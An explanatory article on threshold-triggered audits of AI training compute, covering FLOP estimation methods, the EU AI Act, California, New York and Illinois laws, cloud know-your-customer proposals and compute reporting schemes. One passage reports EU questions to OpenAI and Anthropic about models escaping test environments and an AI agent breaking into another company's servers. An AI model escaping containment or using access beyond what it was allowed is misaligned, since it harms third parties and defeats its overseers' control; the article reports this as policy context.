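# Threshold-triggered audits of large AI training runs, and how labs respond to audit risk

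## What is a threshold-triggered audit of a training run?

A threshold-triggered audit is an outside check on how much computation a company used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is triggered when the training is large enough to meet a condition that a regulator set in advance. Some laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) counts as a possible source of "systemic risk". Its maker must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. The maker counts the operations itself, and an auditor checks that count using records that are not public.

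Statutes call the company a "developer" or a "provider". People in the field mostly say "lab", meaning a company that trains models at or near the frontier of what AI can do.

### Training runs and training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. The lab splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the model. It compares the model's guess at each next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guesses. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, distinguishes this stage, pre-training, from post-training, when the lab tunes the model to follow instructions and works on particular skills such as coding. The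 team pre-trained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for fractions. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare compute to the distance a car has travelled, in which case the chip's rating is like the car's speed.

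### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody tallies the operations one by one. There are two standard estimates, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, give both as formulas. The parameter method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

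The six has a simple origin. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and that is also the figure Meta published. The formula leaves some work out, mainly in the parts of the model whose cost grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues set it against a fuller calculation for the same model, which came to 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut falls about 6 per cent short.

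A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

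The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during training. It falls short of 100 per cent because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Meta's team reported 38 to 43 per cent, or roughly 400 trillion FLOP per second from each H100, compared with a peak of about 1,000 trillion. At that speed, 16,384 chips need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a large run.

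The two methods give similar results when their inputs are good, but they can differ by as much as a factor of two when some inputs are guessed. The parameter method needs the model's design and the size of its dataset, which labs tend to treat as trade secrets, whereas a cloud company that rents out the chips may already hold much of the data the hardware method needs. An auditor can therefore compare two estimates of the same run from different sources. Neither formula specifies which work to include in the total, and people still disagree about items such as synthetic data and later fine-tuning.

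### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about the harm a model could do. Training compute is only an indirect measure of that, but it is known earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Meta's team, by contrast, knew its compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it had the model. It extrapolated from small experimental runs to estimate the best use of that budget, which was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and built a model very close to those figures. Erben and colleagues estimate that a lab can be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins, though they are working from limited public information about how labs plan.

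Compute on this scale is also hard to hide and fairly easy to count compared with the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that their owner can count and keep other people from using. Very few companies can make the advanced ones. The 16,384 chips used to train Llama draw up to 700 watts each, or about 11 megawatts in total, excluding cooling.

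A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because runs that large are too expensive for them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that only a few companies can manage a frontier run, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the number of audits small. However, a fixed threshold covers more labs as computation gets cheaper, and by the figures Heim and Koessler cite, a dollar buys twice as much machine-learning computation every 2.1 years.

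More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but even advocates of compute thresholds concede that each of these links is loose. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and agrees with Heim and Koessler that a threshold should work as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look, while the choice of safety measures should be based on something more precise. The loose link between compute and risk doesn't make it harder for an auditor to establish whether a compute figure is right, but it limits how useful a correct figure is.

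### From threshold to sanction

An audit is one step in a sequence: threshold, report, selection, audit, finding, and sanction. Suppose a lab plans a training run as large as Llama's today, in a place that uses the European threshold.

The reporting threshold is the amount of training compute above which a lab must report a run or meet other legal duties. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the lab is well over the threshold, so it reports. Under the AI Act, it has two weeks to do so once it knows the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would have the report include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the length of the run and the basic design of the model, which covers most of what the two formulas need. The regulator has limited staff, so it selects only some reports for audit. The auditor asks for the records behind the figure, redoes the estimate and looks for contradictions.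 The auditor may find that the figure holds up, that it is false, or that it rests on a debatable reading of the counting rules. A lab that reports a false figure may be fined. It may also still face the duties it was trying to avoid, because European regulators can classify a model as a systemic risk on their own initiative.

An audit trigger is the condition that makes an audit certain or more likely. It is different from the reporting threshold, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because writers on thresholds also talk about triggers. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They largely mean scrutiny of the model, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. In an audit of the training run, an auditor checks the lab's account of how much compute it used.

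The trigger for an audit can be a different number from the threshold, or something other than a number. A regulator might audit every run above some much higher figure, any report whose two estimates disagree badly, a few runs chosen at random each year, or a run that an employee has complained about. It might also look at runs that labs report as just below the threshold, since a lab could have understated the figure for a slightly larger run.

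### Declared runs, undeclared runs and the two errors

All of this assumes that the regulator knows about the run. When a lab declares a run, it gives auditors a figure to test, but somebody has to find an undeclared run before it can be audited. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems with largely separate tools. For declared runs, they suggest comparing the two estimates or asking the cloud company that supplied the chips. Finding undeclared runs might mean keeping a map of large computing clusters or requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers.

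The wording of the law determines whether a lab that understates its training compute files a false report or no report. If only labs above the threshold must report, a lab whose understated figure falls below it files nothing. The AI Act partly avoids this because it generally also requires makers of smaller general-purpose models to record their training compute and provide it on request.

Reporting a low figure would save a lab the cost of the duties above the threshold, which in Europe include risk assessment, cybersecurity and evaluations. Time may matter more than money to a lab in a race. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expected that rivals under competitive pressure might cut corners on testing to release sooner. A lab might also want secrecy, since a report that properly supports its figure reveals something about the model's design, the dataset or the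 cluster. These motives are not evidence that any lab misreports, and Erben and colleagues call under-reporting and non-reporting "theoretical" challenges.

An audit can miss a real violation or wrongly accuse an honest lab, and guarding against one error tends to make the other more common. Suppose an honest lab's run comes to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the hardware estimate and 0.9 × 10^25 by the parameter estimate. An auditor who treats any such gap as deceit will accuse this lab, but one who accepts every gap up to a factor of two will also clear a lab that used 1.8 × 10^25 and reported 0.9 × 10^25. These gaps cause more difficulty for runs near the European threshold than for the Llama-sized run, because half of 3.8 × 10^25 is still over the threshold.

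### Where the idea came from

Proposals for compute thresholds accumulated in 2023. Pistillo and colleagues trace some of them to industry, noting that OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft both suggested the idea that May. Shavit considered how to verify compliance, drawing on nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for a power station or a bomb, so knowing that a country has them isn't enough, and inspectors have to find out how it uses them. Similarly, the same AI chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

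In Shavit's scheme, a "Verifier", usually a government, checks whether a "Prover", the party doing the training, is following the rules. Shavit assumes the Prover will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters in its memory, and the Prover keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the transcripts. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips. Shavit meant the scheme to verify compliance with rules such as a duty to report large runs. It was an outline with open technical problems, and many chips already in use lacked the security features it relies on. Two years later, Erben and colleagues still described the technology as unavailable.

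In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues published the broader argument for governing AI through compute in February 2024, and the options they discussed included compulsory reporting by labs and cloud companies. The European Union adopted the AI Act, which set a lower threshold, in June 2024.

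## What must labs report today, and who checks it?

Of the European and American rules that have used a compute threshold, only the European Union's AI Act now requires labs to have a training compute figure ready for a regulator. California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which labs their laws cover, but each lab calculates its own total. The US federal government had a compute threshold for about fifteen months but no longer has one.

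### The federal threshold that lapsed

Executive Order 14110 drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from labs that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and from companies with very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a standing rule. Every quarter, labs would have had to declare any run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions about it.

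The department had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further. The state laws that followed kept the 10^26 threshold but did not adopt the proposal's most useful feature for an auditor, a regular declaration of large runs before they begin. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, traces the Illinois threshold to the order. The policy researcher Michelle De Mooy finds the same threshold in a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would add independent audits (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

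### The current rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | What the lab reports | To whom | Who may check | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice of crossing the threshold, with supporting information; compute figure in the technical documentation | European Commission | The Commission, through information requests and model evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
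| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk; no compute figure | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No inspector; the Attorney General may sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; no compute figure | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The new office reviews incident reports; the Attorney General may sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day over the disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
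| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a summary of the yearly audit; no compute figure in the official summary | The public; the state emergency agency and Attorney General | An independent auditor whom the lab hires; the Attorney General may sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | Nothing compulsory; early access to the model | Federal government | The National Security Agency and other agencies test the model | None | 2 June 2026 |

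### The European Union

The AI Act has a lower threshold as well as the one at 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, images or video, as Rijo explains in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The developer must record the model's training compute in technical documentation, so a lab that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP still has a written figure that the Commission can request. Labs that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement below 10^25 FLOP and may have no official figure on file.

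Article 52 gives a lab two weeks to notify the Commission when a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The notice must include information showing that the model has met the threshold, and the guidelines specify which operations to count. The lab may also argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject that argument. Few labs are involved. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. The total has probably grown since, and the count excludes any models that labs didn't disclose.

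For the first year these duties applied, the Commission could not fine a lab that ignored them. The power to fine began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date. The Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

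The Commission would mostly depend on documents to check a compute figure. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 allows it to request a lab's documentation and any further information it needs, and that a lab risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers fall short, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. This helps much less with compute, because tests of a model's abilities don't reveal how many operations went into training it. An official would need the lab's own records to redo the estimate. The Act sets no schedule for examining such records and no share of labs that the Commission must examine each year, so officials decide when to ask.

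The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these labs, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. The office asked makers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, including their use of independent evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright because they had not published the required summaries of their training data. Neither set of questions, as Mondaq describes them, was about training compute.

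It is not entirely clear whether the recipients had to reply. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information", though he warns that they were less simple than the title suggests. In the Act's parallel procedure for AI systems, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered but can be fined if it answers incorrectly.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon. She said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned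 of some from the press. The labs themselves, she said, don't always know what their agents are doing. She described information requests as always the first step, after which formal investigations may follow. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still had the questions among its main topics on 24 November.

This is a discouraging precedent for compute figures. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, that company may go public. But a lab can understate its training compute without anyone outside noticing, so the press is much less likely to report it.

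### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes count towards the total. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a lab that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

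When a covered lab releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and forms of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large lab must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played in them. It must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. Any frontier lab has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. None of these disclosures has to include the number of operations the lab used in training.

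The timing of disclosure also makes compute harder to check. A lab becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. The first public document about a model may come only at release, after training is over.

So whether the law covers a lab depends on a number that only the lab calculates. If its engineers put its largest model at 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold, the lab files nothing and the state has no figure to dispute. SB 53 prohibits false statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how a lab manages it and, for large labs, compliance with their own frameworks. It isn't clear that a false compute figure falls under any of these. The Attorney General would probably have to argue instead that the lab failed to publish required documents, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million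 per violation. That argument would work only against a large lab, because the penalty clause doesn't cover smaller ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a broader version of this complaint soon after the law passed. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's backers had narrowed an earlier version to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

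*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, views the law more favorably. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify companies' claims. This description has some merit for safety practices, since officials now receive incident reports and regular risk summaries that they didn't have before. But ARI's argument is stronger on compute, because SB 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a lab's records, and there is no reported compute figure to inspect. Ziosi and colleagues themselves think California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also list which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape its effects for years, and they expect those choices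 to matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have copied the framework.

It isn't clear how many models the law covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on outside analysts, who estimated that only a few models exceeded the new threshold.

An employee is probably the most likely person to expose a lab that has miscounted. SB 53's main protections for staff who report violations apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the chips may not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law still applies, and SB 53 expressly leaves that law intact.

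By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Legislature told it to take account of "external verifiability" and to aim for definitions that people outside the lab can check. It must also consider whether, and how easily, a lab can tell before training that the law will apply to it. Of the current tests, revenue is much easier to verify than compute, because accountants already audit company revenues. But a regulator can't use revenue to identify which of a company's models to worry about. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the definitions would require a new law.

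### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The last round of amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have the same compute threshold, rule on later training and $500 million revenue test. They require nearly the same reports, but New York gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than the 15 days California allows.

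The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and makes the large labs pay its costs. A large lab may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office, and it must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement covers the lab's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, but not training compute. However, the office prescribes the form, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The office may also consider further reporting requirements, so New York could start to collect compute figures by regulation.

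If it did, a lab that entered a false figure would face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it left the figure uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, on top of any penalty the Attorney General might win in court. Whether sums of this size would deter a lab depends on the chance of getting caught. A lab that had put itself below the threshold would still not file a form.

The office will publish a list of the labs that have filed, so rivals and researchers could notice if one is missing. The list is only a weak check, because the statement covers the lab, not each run. A company listed for one model could leave a second model out of its other reports without changing its entry.

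Neither California nor New York has a second source for the data. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. SB 1047, the California bill that failed before SB 53 passed, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. These companies often hold the data needed for a separate estimate of a run.

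### Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California, again counting later training, and requires an annual audit for labs with revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later.

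The lab hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The lab must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to a guide by the software supplier Carahsoft, the results also go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so at least two public bodies will see findings that the lab did not write.

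Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor examines. Crowell & Moring refer to model risks and the measures that reduce them, Carahsoft to whether the lab follows its own safety framework, and WSGR Data Advisor to compliance with the Act. None of these is an audit of training compute, though the last comes closest. An auditor confirming compliance with the whole Act could reasonably ask whether the lab had treated every model above 10^26 as a frontier model, and would need compute records to find out, but would have no reason to ask if the audit only compared the lab's conduct with its framework. Much will depend on what auditors and the state come to regard as normal practice, and the first audits are more than a year away.

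Even on the broad reading, the audit can only reach labs that already accept that the law covers them. A lab that puts its largest model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations doesn't hire an auditor, so nobody independent checks that figure. Illinois has in effect made its reporting threshold its audit trigger, so only large labs above the threshold face a yearly audit. This should help expose labs that neglect their safety commitments. But it does little about a lab that has miscounted and wrongly placed itself below the threshold, and it gives a lab close to the threshold one more reason to come out below it.

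### A capability test in place of a compute threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses cyber capabilities rather than compute to determine which AI models it covers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence agency, then decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". Labs may ask the government whether a model in development has reached that level. If it has, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

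A lab can't get below this line by adjusting its compute count, because the government tests the model itself and the lab doesn't know exactly where the line is. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply the test consistently, and a lab can't tell in advance whether its next model will qualify. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict this before a training run ends. She suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, as export controls have long used public figures for processor speed. She concedes that compute has weaknesses as a screen, including that labs may arrange their work to stay below a threshold.

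Participation is legally voluntary, but De Mooy suspects it is less so in practice, because labs have probably calculated that refusing would be worse for them than complying. She points out that in the order's first eight weeks, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. However, any pressure labs feel is to hand over a model for testing, and the order does not require them to report how much compute they used to train it.

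### Voluntary commitments

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and would look at training compute only if one of those procedures covered it.

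Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a lab would be closer to its training records than any state official is today. But their main job is to assess models and safety practices, and under a voluntary arrangement the lab decides which records they can see.

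## What wider compute reporting has been proposed?

Regulators today learn little about a lab's training compute except from the lab itself. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways for regulators to learn more. The earliest proposals would get the information from companies that rent out AI chips. Later ones would track the chips themselves or have a lab account for everything its chips do. Current laws apply to single models and the runs that produce them, whereas a cloud company sees a customer's total use, and the newest proposals cover all of a lab's compute.

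### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure bill labs by the hour for chip use, so they already have most of the information the hardware method requires. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use this information. They took the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones.

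Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute. They suggested a threshold at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have caught only a handful of customers. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The customer would then have to prove its identity, name its directors and ultimate owners, and describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. If it reached the threshold without completing these checks, the provider would cut it off.

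Providers would keep most of this information in their own files. They would report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because it had strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the best current models needed. A well-known American lab with an ordinary order might never be reported. The scheme was meant mainly to show who was using large amounts of compute, partly to close gaps in export controls. It would help auditors check a lab's compute figure less directly, by ensuring that a second set of records existed.

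A new unit in the Commerce Department would supervise the providers. Egan and Heim wanted it to impose real penalties because of the history of bank reporting. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed many more reports and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Some split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

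Compute structuring means splitting or modifying AI work so that each part falls outside a compute-based rule. Egan and Heim admit that customers could do this under their scheme, especially by spreading work over several providers. Providers could share information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this. They also admit that a provider can't easily verify what a customer is using the chips for, and that customers who care about privacy might move to countries without such rules.

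A customer's total compute use is also a rough guide to the size of any one run. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and refinements can bring the total to two to four times the compute of the training itself, so a customer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have trained a model with only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. The total is more useful as an upper limit on the size of a run. If a lab reports a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and rented no more than 10^25 in all, the true figure can't be much higher than the reported one unless the lab also had chips elsewhere.

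*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more active role for cloud providers and reporting closer to the level of the single training run. In one example, a lab tells its provider that it is training several small models and no large one. The provider checks this against its own data and flags any mismatch for investigation. It could also refuse to supply compute for a run above the threshold until the lab proved that it had notified the government. Riskier activities might need continuous monitoring, while spot checks could be enough for the rest. The paper suggests that providers could do much of this with billing records and machine data such as power use and network traffic, without reading a customer's code or training data.

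Heim and colleagues also extend the scheme to companies that use their own chips, a step Egan and Heim had left for further study, so a lab could not avoid the scheme by calling its use of compute "internal". The extension is necessary because many of the most advanced labs own their data centres or have close partnerships with a provider. But the provider's records are a weaker check on the lab's if the provider is the lab's parent company or a major investor in it, because the provider then has an interest in what the lab reports. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that these ties complicate oversight.

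They describe their paper as a conceptual model and concede that a determined customer might disguise what it is running. To catch customers who split a run between providers, they would watch how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer using compute as fast as a reportable run requires would deserve attention even if its total with that provider is still below the threshold.

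The US government has since adopted a form of know-your-customer rule, though it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The department treats a data centre as a potential violator if its operator won't answer questions about its customers. The rule could show officials who is renting chips, but it doesn't require anyone to report how much compute went into a model.

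### Registers and treaties

A regulator looking for undeclared runs could start with a list of the places where they might happen. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had required owners of very large clusters to report their locations. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Heim and colleagues noted that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training. By their figures, 60,000 H100s could train a model past 10^26 operations in 90 days.

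The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would cover almost every large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be exempt from both. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the permitted maximum, and even Trinity Large would slightly exceed it. The paper sets the limits low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

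The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many small companies and university departments. To enforce it, governments would need a nearly complete register of AI chips. They would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until the coalition had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. The proposal assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other, so each would also verify the other's compliance independently.

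The limit on chips makes the ban much harder to evade than the lower threshold. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore skip the approval stage quite easily but would have little hope of completing a prohibited run unless they combined many such clusters.

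Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections could leak secrets, that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian control, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They accept these drawbacks because they expect the race to superintelligence to end in something worse, possibly human extinction. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely will find the sacrifice far too great. But a government could adopt the register without the ban, requiring owners to declare their clusters while still letting them train whatever they liked.

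### Reporting a whole company's compute

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Several proposals followed that needed a measure other than the size of single training runs. Much of a lab's progress comes from experiments and data generation, so a threshold for single runs can't show how quickly the lab is improving its models. The share of its chips that it devotes to making models more capable is more informative.

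Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have the most detailed design for reporting this share. It has four steps.

First, the lab keeps a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For research and development, the lab also logs the code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs that it launched. For inference, which means running a finished model, it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. It also keeps inference transcripts, unless it has agreed to retain no data for that customer. In one example, a research job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to train on a dataset of web pages.

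The lab then converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and classifies the work, mainly by whether it counts as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen define this broadly, as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. AI classifiers would sort the entries with help from human reviewers. The lab also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for instance because chips were broken or newly installed.

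The result looks like this in their example of a lab that has not slowed down:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

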